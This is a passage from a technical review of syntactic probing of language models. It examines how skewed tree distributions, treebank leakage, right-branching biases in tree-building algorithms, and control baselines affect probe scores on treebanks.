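The skew changes with sentence length. *The risks of mixing dependency lengths from sequences of different length* (2013) plots average link length against the number of words in treebanks of Basque, Catalan, Spanish and Czech, and warns against pooling sentences of different lengths. One of Gerdes's results illustrates the danger. For links between content words, the ratio of real to shuffled link length was 0.55 in languages that put the object before the verb and 0.41 in languages that put the verb first. Gerdes attributes the higher ratio to lower shuffled distances. In a shuffled sentence of n words, the expected distance between two linked words is (n + 1)/3, whatever the tree, so the lower shuffled distances must come from shorter sentences. Gerdes instead attributes them to the tighter constraints of verb-final structures.

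There is better evidence that verb-final languages differ. Gerdes cites a 2023 study by Dyer that also found a weaker preference for short links in verb-final languages, using a parallel corpus of 35 languages so that the sentences had similar content. But average link lengths did not differ significantly between Gerdes's two groups, so there is no strong reason to expect the chain to do much worse in one of them.

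Languages also differ in how quickly links become rarer as distance grows. *The distribution of syntactic dependency distances* (2022) fitted eight mathematical models to the distances in a range of languages, and the best model for English was not the best for Arabic or Japanese. A position-only baseline from one language may therefore be a poor estimate for another, even if their average link lengths are similar.

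The annotation scheme can change the chain's score even on a single sentence. In "The dog slept in the garden", Universal Dependencies (UD) makes "garden" depend on "slept" and "in" depend on "garden". A related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes "in" depend on "slept" and "garden" depend on "in". The chain, which links each word to the next, matches three of the five links under UD and four under SUD.

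Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared UD and SUD in 13 languages. Switching from UD to SUD reduced the average link length from 3.13 to 2.94 in English and from 2.49 to 2.08 in Japanese. It also made the trees taller, and the average height in Japanese rose from 4.40 to 8.18 links. They then trained structural probes on a multilingual BERT under both schemes, using a second probe for depth to determine each link's direction.

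Kulmizev and colleagues found that probes scored higher under UD than under SUD in most languages. Probes that mainly linked neighbours should have scored higher under SUD, where links are shorter. In the middle layers, the probes did about 3 points better under UD on average, and the gap exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. Ordinary parsers scored almost the same under both schemes, 89.9% and 89.6%, so SUD trees are not simply harder to learn.

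This seems to be decent but inconclusive evidence that the probes used more than proximity. A link counts towards the score only if its direction is right, and directions may be harder to recover from taller trees. Average link length is also only a rough guide to the share of neighbouring words that are linked. Scoring the chain under both schemes would be a more direct test.

The differences between languages also indicate that short links alone do not guarantee a high probe score. Turkish links had an average length of 2.21, among the shortest in the sample, but the BERT probe found only 52% of them, compared with 71% in Russian, where the average was 3.28. The Russian treebank was much larger, but cutting all the treebanks to the size of the Turkish one made little difference overall.

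### Right-branching and left-branching languages

Constituency trees are also skewed, toward one side of the sentence. A right-branching tree contains every span that runs to the end of the sentence, so it matches exactly the true phrases that end with the last word. A left-branching tree matches exactly those that begin with the first word.

English usually puts the head of a phrase first, with verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns. In "books of friends of Tarō", each phrase opens inside the previous one and they all close together at the end:

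[books [of [friends [of Tarō]]]]

The Japanese equivalent, "Tarō no tomodachi no hon", has the opposite structure, because "no" (roughly "of") follows its noun and the head comes last:

[[[[Tarō no] tomodachi] no] hon]

A right-branching guess matches every phrase in the English example, and a left-branching guess matches every phrase in the Japanese one. In a full English sentence, the left-branching guess matches little beyond the subject and the sentence itself, so its F1 is far lower than the right-branching guess's. *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (2020) reports 8.7 for left-branching and 39.4 for right-branching.

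The pattern reverses in Japanese treebanks, where the left-branching guess scores higher. *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* (2021) reports an F1 of 29.4 for the left-branching guess and 9.8 for the right-branching guess on Japanese sentences of up to 40 words, and 51.6 and 22.9 on sentences of up to ten words.

Korean also puts heads last, but the results for it conflict. *Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences* (2023) reports 27.2 for left-branching and 7.6 for right-branching. In *Heads-up!*, the right-branching guess was slightly ahead in Korean, at 21.1 to 16.5, and also in Basque, another language that mostly puts heads last. Word order is therefore not a reliable way to choose the baseline, and one has to score both guesses on the treebank in question.

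Punctuation may be part of the reason. In *Heads-up!*, the right-branching guess scored 1.3 in French and 0.0 in Hebrew, although both languages usually put heads first. If the evaluation treats the final full stop as a word, every phrase in a right-branching tree includes it, while most true phrases end just before it. The guess would then get nearly every phrase wrong even though its branching direction is correct. A researcher who compared a probe with this version of the guess would greatly overestimate how much the probe had learned.

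*Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) stresses that the right-branching baseline "encodes a significant fact about English structure" and that a system can have some success without beating it. That is reasonable for the unsupervised parsers the baseline was first used to judge, since they have never seen a tree and have to discover the branching direction themselves. But a probe learns the direction from its training trees, so if it only matches the baseline, its score is no evidence that the language model represents phrases.

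### When test trees repeat training trees

If a few trees are very common, many test sentences will have a tree that also occurs in the training data. In "Some Languages Seem Easier to Parse Because Their Treebanks Leak" (2020), Anders Søgaard proposed that this overlap explains much of the difference in parsing accuracy between treebanks. He compared the shapes of directed trees, ignoring words, labels and word order, and measured leakage as the share of test trees whose shape occurs in the training data. Apart from training set size, this share predicted accuracy better than any other factor he considered.

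Søgaard co-wrote a replication that overturned most of this. In *Replicating and Extending "Because Their Treebanks Leak"*, Anderson, Søgaard and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021) pointed out that leakage depends heavily on sentence length. A five-word sentence can have only nine directed tree shapes, so almost every five-word test sentence has a shape that appears in the training data. A twenty-word sentence can have 12,826,228, and hardly any long test sentence has a shape that appears in the training data. Across treebanks, the rank correlation between leakage and average test sentence length was between −0.91 and −0.96.

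The original study used 33 treebanks. Anderson and colleagues added results from two more parsers on 90 and 94 treebanks, and repeated the original analysis with ten random splits of the data. In most cases, the fitted model predicted accuracy worse than guessing the average. Leakage had no significant correlation with accuracy once they controlled for sentence length and training set size.

They did find a strong effect when they held these two factors fixed. They took nine treebanks with more than 1,200 sentences of exactly 12 words, trained a parser on 1,000 sentences from each, and tested it on sets of 200. Leakage ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.82. But most of the variation in leakage came from differences between treebanks. A treebank with little variety in its 12-word trees would have high leakage, and its trees might also be easier to predict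 for other reasons. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the parser benefits from having seen a particular shape or from the low variety of trees in general, though both would result from a skewed tree distribution.

Krasner, Wanner and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Revisiting the Effects of Leakage on Dependency Parsing*, noticed the more basic problem that Søgaard had reported how much of the variation in accuracy leakage explained, which doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls with leakage. In his data, the rank correlation between the two was −0.19, so treebanks with more leakage tended to have slightly lower accuracy.

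They argued that whole trees are the wrong unit, because these parsers score pairs of words and then assemble a tree from the scores. To test this, they deleted every adjective attached to a subject from German training data. A parser trained on the remaining data still attached 1,698 adjectives to subjects on a test set that contained 3,166 such adjectives. It had presumably learned from adjectives attached to other nouns.

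Krasner and colleagues therefore proposed a smaller unit, consisting of a word, its head and its dependents. Unlabeled units were useless because every one the parsers produced already occurred in the training data. With labels on both words and links, the rank correlation between overlap and accuracy was 0.54 on Søgaard's data and 0.65 for UDify, a newer multilingual parser. These results are much better than those for whole trees, but larger treebanks contain more of these units and also produce better parsers. In a regression that included treebank size, the new measure explained none of the variation in accuracy.

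The exception was parsing a language with no training data of its own. For 35 such languages, labelled overlap explained about 21% of the variation in UDify's accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. In experiments on Faroese with parsers trained on related languages, Krasner and colleagues found that test sentences with repeated shapes were much easier to parse. But those sentences were also much shorter. Across the treebanks, sentences with repeated shapes averaged 8.4 words and the others 21.6. Krasner and colleagues concluded that short, easy sentences are more likely to leak, rather than that leakage makes sentences easy.

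The choice of treebanks can affect such conclusions too. Alonso-Alonso, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2022), in *The Fragility of Multi-Treebank Parsing Evaluation*, compared three parsers on eight sets of treebanks, most of them from earlier studies. Of the two strongest parsers, one came first by a narrow margin on three sets, and the other came first on the remaining five. Probing studies that use a single English treebank are at least as exposed to this problem.

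### From parsers to probes

The argument about units also applies to the structural probe, which predicts a value for each pair of words and then looks for a spanning tree. The probe benefits when the same pairs of positions are linked in many sentences, even if the whole tree never appeared in training, and leakage does not measure this. For example, the chain 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and the tree with the links 1–3, 1–4, 2–4 and 3–5 have the same undirected shape but no links in common. A treebank could therefore have complete leakage in Søgaard's sense and still be hard to guess from position.

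The labelled units are less useful here because the structural probe does not predict labels. A closer equivalent would be the UUAS of the majority tree on the test set, which measures how often the links common in training recur in the same positions. Anderson and colleagues' experiment would also be worth repeating with probes at a fixed sentence length, using this score instead of leakage.

None of the three leakage studies trained a probe, so the size of the effect on probes is unknown. A full parser has enough capacity to learn how particular words behave, as the German experiment suggests. A probe learns only a matrix, so if the language model's vectors did not already contain this information, proximity might be its best substitute. Deleting one construction from a probe's training data would help show whether the probe relies on typical positions or reads syntax from the vectors.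 If it reads syntax, it should still find many of the links that the construction puts in unusual places, but if it relies on typical positions, it should miss them.

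## Tree-building algorithms that favour certain shapes

A structural probe picks up the skew from its training trees, but some methods train on no parses. They take numbers from a language model, such as how much the vectors of neighbouring words differ, and pass them to a fixed algorithm that builds a constituency tree. If the algorithm tends to produce shapes that are common in English, F1 can be high even when the numbers contain no syntactic information.

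### Cutting a sentence at its gaps

The simplest such algorithm uses one score for each gap between neighbouring words. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* calls this score a syntactic distance. A high score means that the words on either side probably belong to different phrases. The algorithm cuts the sentence at the highest-scoring gap, then cuts each part at its own highest-scoring gap, and continues until only single words remain.

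If the scores for "Old dogs chase cats" are 0.2 for old–dogs, 0.9 for dogs–chase and 0.5 for chase–cats, the first cut falls between "dogs" and "chase", which gives [[Old dogs] [chase cats]]. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would instead give the right-branching tree, [Old [dogs [chase cats]]].

With random scores, this algorithm does not favour left or right. Three scores can come in six orders. Two of these put the highest score in the middle and give the balanced tree, and each of the other four gives a different tree. The right-branching and left-branching trees therefore each have a probability of 1/6.

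### A parser that leans to the right

Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, examined a variant that several papers had used. It scores each word instead of each gap between words, and cuts just before the highest-scoring word, or just after it if that word comes first. Going through all 24 orders of four word scores shows the effect of this change.

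| Tree over words 1 to 4 | Random gap scores | Random word scores |
|---|---|---|
| [1 [2 [3 4]]] (right-branching) | 2/12 | 5/12 |
| [1 [[2 3] 4]] | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| [[1 2] [3 4]] | 4/12 | 3/12 |
|  4] | 2/12 | 2/12 |
| [[[1 2] 3] 4] (left-branching) | 2/12 | 1/12 |

This happens because the algorithm can use the highest-scoring word's score again after the cut. The word is now first in the right-hand part and still has the highest score there, so the next cut separates it from the rest. The algorithm can't reuse a gap score this way, because the gap lies outside both parts after the cut.

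Dyer and colleagues found that, with random scores, the right-most phrase of any given length is twice as likely as the left-most one. The parser produces a phrase of ℓ words at the start of the sentence only if the next word scores higher than every word in the phrase, which has probability 1/(ℓ + 1). It produces a phrase of ℓ words at the end if either the phrase's first word or the word before the phrase has the highest score of these ℓ + 1 words, which has probability 2/(ℓ + 1).

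The parser also cannot produce some trees. Dyer and colleagues' example is [[some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards]]. The parser cuts between "trees" and "grow" only if "grow" has the highest score. It must then separate "grow" from "branches leftwards", so "grow branches" cannot be a phrase. This is the only one of the 14 binary trees over five words that the parser cannot produce, but the share of missing trees grows with sentence length. For ten words, it can produce 2,327 of the 4,862 binary trees.

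On English, the parser gains more from its bias towards right-branching trees than it loses from being unable to build some trees, though the net gain is small when the word scores are random. In Dyer and colleagues' simulations on the Penn Treebank test set, the average F1 was 19.9 for this parser, 18.3 for binary trees drawn uniformly and 16.8 for the parser's mirror image, which cuts after the highest-scoring word.

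The difference was much larger with scores from a real model. Dyer and colleagues used an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and erases part of its memory at each step. They scored each word by how much the LSTM erased there. The LSTM reached an F1 of 47.0, close to the 47.7 of a network designed to learn phrase structure. With the mirror-image parser, the same word scores gave an F1 of 33.8, below the 39.8 of plain right-branching trees. Some of this 13-point difference may not be bias. If the LSTM erases most at the first word of a new phrase, the parser should cut before that word, but the mirror-image parser cuts after it.

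*An Imitation Learning Approach to Unsupervised Parsing* (Li, Mou and Keller, 2019) points out that the bias was easy to miss because the paper introducing the parser describes the neutral gap method in its main text, while its code and reported results used the biased one. The neutral method gave poor scores.

They also measured how much the right-branching baseline depends on punctuation. On sentences from a collection built for testing inference, right-branching trees had an F1 of 58.5 without punctuation and 18.5 with it. The parser's F1 was 46.0 without punctuation, 12.5 points below the baseline, and 51.6 with it, 33.1 points above the baseline.

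### Reading trees from masked words

*Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies a different algorithm to BERT. It hides one word, say "flight" in "I prefer a morning flight", and records the vector BERT computes in its place. It then hides "morning" as well and measures how far the vector for "flight" moves. A large move means that "morning" strongly influences BERT's prediction of "flight". Repeating this for every ordered pair of words gives a table of influences.

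Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MART, builds a constituency tree by cutting the sentence where the average influence is high within the two parts and low between them, then repeating this on each part. After each cut, it also separates the first word of the right-hand part from the rest, as Dyer and colleagues' parser does. Wu and colleagues added this step to make the comparison with earlier systems fair, and report that leaving it out lowered the score by only 0.9 points.

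BERT's trees score 1.3 points higher than right-branching ones on WSJ10, the Penn Treebank sentences of up to ten words, and 2.3 points higher on WSJ23, the full test set. In *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) also ran MART on random vectors and on distances computed from the true tree.

| Source of the tree | F1 on WSJ10 | F1 on WSJ23 |
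|---|---|---|
| MART with distances from the true tree | 67.0 | 50.1 |
| MART with BERT | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| MART with random vectors | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| Right-branching trees | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| Left-branching trees | 19.6 | 9.0 |

Random vectors get most of BERT's score on short sentences. Dyer and colleagues simulated uniformly drawn trees on WSJ10 and got a score of 33.7. The algorithm adds about 18 points to that, and BERT adds another 6.4. On the full test set, the algorithm adds about 11 points and BERT adds another 12.4.

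Even with distances from the true tree, MART scores only 67.0 and 50.1, so its scores can reveal little about what a model encodes. BERT closes about 40% of the gap between random vectors and true distances on short sentences, and about 60% on the full test set. That gain seems too large to dismiss, but syntax may not explain all of it. Random vectors also lack information about word position and about which words tend to occur together, and either could account for part of BERT's lead.

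Niu and colleagues also compared MART's trees with right-branching ones. The F1 was 78.6 on WSJ10 and 56.1 on WSJ23, compared with 58.0 and 42.1 against the treebank parses, so MART's trees are closer to right-branching trees than to the treebank parses. These scores somewhat exaggerate the difference, because MART's trees and right-branching trees are both binary, while treebank parses are often flatter.

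Niu and colleagues tested the method more directly and found evidence against it. If words in the same phrase influence each other strongly, neighbouring words should influence each other only weakly when a major phrase boundary separates them. The researchers therefore expected a strong negative correlation between influence and syntactic distance, but found weak positive correlations, with averages between 0.15 and 0.30.

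Wu and colleagues built dependency trees from the same influences, and whether BERT beat the chain depended on the algorithm. They scored links with their directions and gave every method the true root. On a treebank of 1,000 English sentences, an algorithm that forbids crossing links found 41.7% of the links, the chain found 35.0%, and an algorithm that allows crossings found 33.2%. Forbidding crossings is reasonable for English, but it also favours links between neighbouring words. With an untrained BERT, the algorithm that forbids crossings found only 10.2% of the links, so forbidding them does not produce a high score by itself.

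### Adding the preference on purpose

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, used the neutral gap method. They scored each gap by how much the two words beside it differ, either in their vectors or in their attention distributions over the sentence. Among eight models, F1 on the Penn Treebank test set ranged from 32.4 for BERT-base to 40.1 for XLNet-base. An untrained XLNet scored about 20 and random trees 18.1. Since the algorithm favours neither left-branching nor right-branching trees, most of the gain over the untrained network must come from training. Some of it may come from selection, because Kim and colleagues used parsed sentences to choose the best layer, attention head and distance measure for each trained model, but averaged over distance measures for the untrained one.

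Right-branching trees scored 39.4, and only XLNet-base beat them. Kim and colleagues then added a right-branching preference to the gap scores. For a sentence with m gaps, the new score of gap i is

d_i + λ · (average gap score) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

With λ = 1.5, the first gap gains 1.5 times the average score and the last gains nothing, so the algorithm tends to cut early gaps first. BERT-base's score rose from 32.4 to 42.3 and XLNet-base's from 40.1 to 48.3, and all eight models now score higher than right-branching trees.

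Kim and colleagues reason that the preference would have changed little if the models' own scores had already reflected the way English branches. They conclude that the models do not properly capture this property, at least as measured by their method, which compares neighbouring words and so may be poor at finding large phrases. With the preference, the share of verb phrases found using XLNet-base rose from 26% to 50%, and the share of subordinate clauses from 35% to 62%. Both are often long phrases that run to the end of the sentence. The share of noun phrases, which are usually shorter, fell slightly, from 56% to 53%.

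The untrained network is no longer a suitable baseline once the algorithm favours right-branching trees. If all the gap scores were equal, the added term alone would determine the order of the cuts and produce the right-branching tree, which has an F1 of 39.4 without using any information from a model. BERT-base scores 2.9 points higher than this, and XLNet-base scores 8.9 points higher.

An algorithm's preference for certain shapes can almost completely determine the trees it builds. With this preference, BERT-base's score on a second set of sentences rose from 36.1 to 52.7, while right-branching trees scored 51.9. BERT-base also found nearly the same share of each type of phrase as right-branching trees did. For example, it found 70% of verb phrases, compared with 75% for right-branching trees, and both found 30% of adverb phrases.

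### The case for methods without training

Wu and colleagues avoid trained probes because they worry that a probe may learn the task itself. Kim and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained a linear layer on Penn Treebank parses to predict gap scores from the vectors of an untrained XLNet. The F1 was 41.2, about twice what the same network scored without this training and slightly higher than the score for right-branching trees. Training on parses can therefore add about 20 points even when the language model has learned nothing.

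Niu and colleagues reply that a fixed algorithm can also contain information about trees, and that MART's score on random vectors is a sign of this. They prefer trained probes, with tests that remove one source of information at a time.

A fixed algorithm need not favour trees that branch to one side. Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, adapted the tests linguists use to identify phrases. They replaced each candidate phrase with a single mask, masked everything around it, or moved it to the start or end of the sentence, and measured how much BERT's vectors changed. Small changes indicate a phrase. They then searched all binary trees for the one with the smallest total change, instead of splitting the sentence one cut at a time.

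With BERT-base, Li and Lu's method scored an F1 of 49.0, compared with 42.1 for MART and 39.8 for right-branching trees. It found 65% of noun phrases and 74% of prepositional phrases, while right-branching trees found 25% and 42%. But it found only 39% of verb phrases, compared with 72% for right-branching trees. An algorithm that merely favoured right-branching trees would not show this pattern, so the breakdown by phrase type is better evidence than the total F1. Li and Lu used parsed sentences to choose the layer, so the method is not fully unsupervised.

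### Running the algorithm on random input

The safest way to measure an algorithm's contribution is to run it on random input and report that score next to the model's. With random distances, the structural probe's minimum spanning tree algorithm has an expected UUAS of 2/n, the chance level, so the algorithm alone does not inflate the score.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, ran the test on several constituency methods, in English and in English with the words of every sentence in reverse order. Reversal turns right-branching trees into left-branching ones, so a neutral method should score the same on both. With random scores, gap cutting had an F1 of 18.3 in both directions. MART had 26.1 on normal English and 15.4 on reversed English. (These figures are lower than Niu and colleagues' partly because they pool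 the phrases of all sentences.)

They also trained their own BERT models, one on normal text and one on reversed text. With MART, the model trained on normal text scored 35.8, the same as right-branching trees. With gap cutting, the models scored 24.9 on normal English and 25.2 on reversed English. These lower scores are more convincing evidence of syntax because they are about seven points above those for random input in both directions.

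A bias towards one tree shape can help in one language and hurt in another. In German, right-branching trees scored only 8.0, and MART with random scores got 9.0, about half of what gap cutting got. The benefit also varies among languages that mostly branch right. *On Eliciting Syntax from Language Models via Hashing* (2024) reports an F1 of 20.0 for right-branching trees in Chinese, about half the English figure.

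Random scores test only the final step. Li and colleagues also randomized the attention weights and computed the gap scores from those. With the causal attention of GPT-style models, gap cutting scored 20.4 on normal English and 13.2 on reversed English, although the algorithm is neutral. They attribute this to attention spreading more thinly as the number of earlier words grows, so that neighbouring words differ most near the start of the sentence and the algorithm cuts there first. The difference disappeared when every word could attend to every other. Randomizing the network itself and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged is therefore a better test.

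Testing with random numbers is not enough for parsers that learn from raw text, because a bias towards one branching direction may develop during training. Reversing the text is also an incomplete test. Ishii and Miyao (2023), in *Tree-shape Uncertainty for Analyzing the Inherent Branching Bias of Unsupervised Parsing Models*, point out that a left-branching and a right-branching grammar can generate the same sentences, so the text may not reveal which way its trees branch. They therefore combined each set of sentences with a reversed copy in which they had consistently swapped words for one another, so that the combined text gave a parser no evidence for either direction.

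Ishii and Miyao trained three unsupervised parsers on such text. The one using the biased rule from Dyer and colleagues' analysis still produced right-branching trees, and a second showed no preference. The third built almost entirely right-branching trees after training on text made from short Penn Treebank sentences, but favoured left-branching trees when the training text also included longer ones. The result of a check on one dataset may therefore not hold for another.

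## Controls on the probe and on the representation

Running a tree-building algorithm on random input reveals any preference built into the algorithm. A trained probe is harder to test because it learns its preference for typical trees from the treebank. To measure this preference, a control must keep word positions in the vectors, so that the probe can still produce typical trees, and keep the usual distribution of target trees, so that producing typical trees still raises the probe's score. Researchers designed most existing controls for other purposes, and most of them remove either the word positions or the usual distribution.

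### Vectors without learned syntax

Hewitt and Manning kept the probe, the treebank and the training procedure the same, and replaced the language model's vectors with less informative ones. They built all the replacements from ELMo's bottom layer, where each word's vector depends only on its spelling.

| Vectors | What they contain | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, bottom layer | The word's own spelling | 26.8% | 0.44 |
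| Distance-weighted averages | All the words, with nearer ones counting more | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Untrained recurrent network | All the words, mixed by random weights | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | Whatever pre-training put there | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The chain, which ignores the words, gets 48.9% on the same treebank, 22 points more than a probe given every word's spelling. The probe does worse because the spelling vectors contain no positions. In "I saw the dog chase the cat", both occurrences of "the" have the same vector. The predicted distance between them is zero whatever the matrix B is, so the minimum spanning tree wrongly links them. Both are also equally far from "dog" and equally far from "cat", so the distances don't show which "the" belongs to which noun. The probe still scores well above the 10% expected by chance for a twenty-word sentence, presumably because it learns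 that some kinds of word tend to attach to others. But it cannot reproduce the chain, so its low score is not evidence that the treebank is hard to guess.

The weighted averages reintroduce information about word position. Each word's vector is replaced by an average of all the vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve with each step away from that word. If the original vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, the squared distances between words one, two and three positions apart are in the ratio 1 : 2.25 : 3.25, except near the ends of the sentence. Neighbours are closest, so even before training, the minimum spanning tree is the chain that links each word to the next. The trained probe scores only 2.8 points more than this chain.

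The untrained recurrent network reads the sentence in both directions with random weights. It scores almost 11 points more than the chain, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly the chain with simple deviations. Of their baselines, this one comes closest to measuring the confound, because the probe trains on real trees and the vectors contain some information about position. BERT-large scores 22.7 points more than this network and 33.6 more than the chain.

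The 22.7 points could underestimate or overestimate what BERT-large contributes beyond typical tree shapes. The baseline's 59.8% includes rules about particular words, such as "the" attaching to a noun on its right. These rules are not part of the tree distribution, so subtracting them makes the estimate too low. But an untrained recurrent network tends to retain little information about a word after a few steps, whereas BERT-large's vectors encode linear distance almost perfectly. A probe on BERT-large may therefore exploit typical shapes that a probe on the untrained network cannot, which would make the estimate too high. An untrained BERT that keeps its position vectors would be a closer match.

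### Models trained on text without word order

An untrained network also lacks everything a model learns about individual words. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) used a narrower control in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They pre-trained a RoBERTa model on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence, so it could learn which words occur together but not their order in a sentence. They trained another model on words drawn independently according to their frequency, so its training text had no sentences.

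They then trained probes on ordinary Penn Treebank sentences to find each word's head. They also tested the models without a probe, by checking whether each model preferred the correct singular or plural verb when another noun stood between the subject and the verb. Random guessing would score 50% on that test.

| Pre-training text | Heads found, linear probe | Heads found, nonlinear probe | Correct verb form |
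|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 66.5% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 57.2% | 79.4% | 59.0% |
| Words drawn at random | 57.3% | 80.1% | 65.4% |

A nonlinear probe found 80% of the heads using a model that had never been trained on a sentence, only 7 points fewer than with the ordinary model. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the probe with a state-of-the-art parser, the choice of model made no difference. Yet the verb test shows that the models differ greatly in how well they capture syntax. Most of the probes' scores must therefore come from what the probes learned from the treebank, using vectors that identify words and their positions. The experiment can't separate the effect of typical tree shapes from that of rules about particular words, since every probe could learn both.

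Vigneaux and colleagues ran the structural probe on the same shuffled-sentence model, also with Penn Treebank sentences, and got a very different result. UUAS was 0.093 at the best layer, compared with 0.815 for BERT-base, and at least 0.084 at every other layer. These scores are about what guessing would give. They count 800,466 links in the treebank's 39,832 training sentences, so the average sentence has about 21 words, and the chance level of 2/n for a sentence of n words is about 9.5%.

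The two results are hard to reconcile because Sinha and colleagues' score requires the right direction as well as the right link, so it should be the lower one. Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues used a simplified parser as their probe. It can treat a word differently as a head and as a dependent, so it can learn that "the" needs a noun to its right. The structural probe cannot make this distinction because it uses only a symmetric distance between words.

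But this does not explain why the structural probe scored so far below the 26.8% that Hewitt and Manning got from spelling alone. Their matrix could use all the dimensions and Vigneaux and colleagues' only 64, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. The shuffled model's vectors also appear to contain what the probe needs. Sinha and colleagues identified words in a sentence from the shuffled model's vectors with 64.0% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary model. After further training on ordinary text, the shuffled model scored 89.7% on PAWS, a paraphrase test that depends on word order, while a model without position vectors scored 57.2%.

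A fault in the set-up, such as matching vectors to the wrong words, would produce chance scores at every layer, and the published results do not rule this out. A part-of-speech probe on the same vectors would quickly check for this, because it should score well if the vectors and words match.

Vigneaux and colleagues take the shuffled model as evidence that the distance effects they found in other models do not come from the treebank itself. Even if the 0.093 is correct, it gives this argument limited support. A probe that scores at chance has failed to recover even the chain, so it cannot have been using position. BERT's vectors contain position information, and we cannot infer from the shuffled model's score how much a probe on BERT gains from it.

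### Deleting position from the vectors

A more direct control would be to delete position from a trained model's vectors and measure how much of the tree score remains. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how easily such a deletion can fail. Jiang trained small models on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and used probes to read the answer from their vectors. After deleting the direction that a probe relied on, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was just as accurate as the old one (0.988 and 0.987 in one case) because other directions contained the same information.

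Deleting more directions helped only partly. On the bracket task, Jiang removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, and a new probe still got 31% to 45% right, compared with 9% for uniform guessing. Even removing 100 random directions eliminated 31% to 64% of the models' accuracy above chance.

Information about word position may be just as hard to remove cleanly from a language model. Limisiewicz and Mareček found 23 dimensions of BERT-large that were used to predict both tree distance and linear distance, so deleting position information would probably remove some syntactic information too. A researcher who tried it should train a new position probe afterwards to confirm that the position information is gone. They should also compare the drop in the tree score with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions.

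### Arbitrary labels and selectivity

The other kind of control keeps the vectors and changes what the probe has to predict. In Hewitt and Liang's control task for parsing, each word in the vocabulary is arbitrarily given one of three rules (attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last) and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe can learn the rules only by memorising which one goes with each word.

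A probe that ignores the words can still have high selectivity, and the ten invented five-word sentences from earlier show how high. The best position-only tree gets 67.5% of their links right with the directions. On the arbitrary labels, a position-only guess is right a third of the time for the three middle words. It is right two thirds of the time for the first and last words, where two of the rules coincide. For a sentence of n words, the expected accuracy is

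(n + 2) / (3n)

or 46.7% for five words. The probe would have a selectivity of about 21 points without using any information about the words.

More generally, suppose a probe gets P points on the real task from typical tree shapes and another G from syntax, and that its accuracy on the control task is C. Then

selectivity = P + G − C

C depends on how easily the probe can identify words and how often test words occurred in training, but not on how skewed the real trees are. If one treebank is easier to guess than another, the resulting difference in P changes selectivity by the same amount.

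A further obstacle for structural probes is that the arbitrary attachments generally do not form a tree. If every word were attached to itself, for example, there would be no links between words, so tree distances would be undefined and the structural probe would have nothing to train on.

Selectivity can also be negative. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 points during pre-training. Using EWT, they trained linear probes to predict the distance and direction to each word's head (nine classes) and the word's depth in the tree (twelve classes). For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed label, drawn at random according to the real labels' frequencies. Selectivity was negative for both tasks at every checkpoint in both models.

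Wang and colleagues explain that the control requires only a word's identity, which a linear probe can easily read from the vectors. The distance to the head and the depth in the tree are harder to predict because they depend more on the rest of the sentence. Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the timing of learning on these tasks.

This version of the control subtracts a probe's score on arbitrary labels from its score on the real ones, which corrects for one part of the skew. The arbitrary labels occur with about the same frequencies as the real ones, so always guessing the most common class should score about the same on both, and the subtraction cancels it. The subtraction doesn't cancel what a probe gains from a word's position in the sentence, because position constrains only the real labels. The first word can't have its head to the left, and the last word can't have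 its head to the right.

Negative selectivity is not enough to determine whether a probe relies on typical tree shapes. Suppose that the most common real label covers 30% of the words, and that a probe correctly predicts 60% of the real labels and 80% of the arbitrary ones. On the real labels, the probe scores 30 points higher than always guessing the most common one. Its selectivity is −20 points whether that gain comes from syntax or from word position.

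Changes in selectivity are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that control scores changed very little during pre-training compared with real scores. Selectivity for head distance and depth rose steadily, but it would also have risen if position had become easier to decode.

Another of their results shows how much selectivity depends on memorisation. In tasks about the frequency of word sequences, they tested only on sequences that did not occur in the probe's training data. The control probe could not memorise these and did worse than always predicting the average, so its score was negative. Subtracting that score made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

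### Randomly generated trees

Limisiewicz and Mareček used a control that suits the structural probe. They gave each EWT sentence a randomly generated tree and trained the probe to predict distances in it. On BERT-large, the correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.242 for random trees and 0.843 for real ones. The 0.242 was measured on the probe's training sentences, where memorising would have helped, so the probe evidently cannot memorise many arbitrary trees. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that it learned some general properties of trees. For example, two words that are both linked to a third must be at distance 2 from each other.

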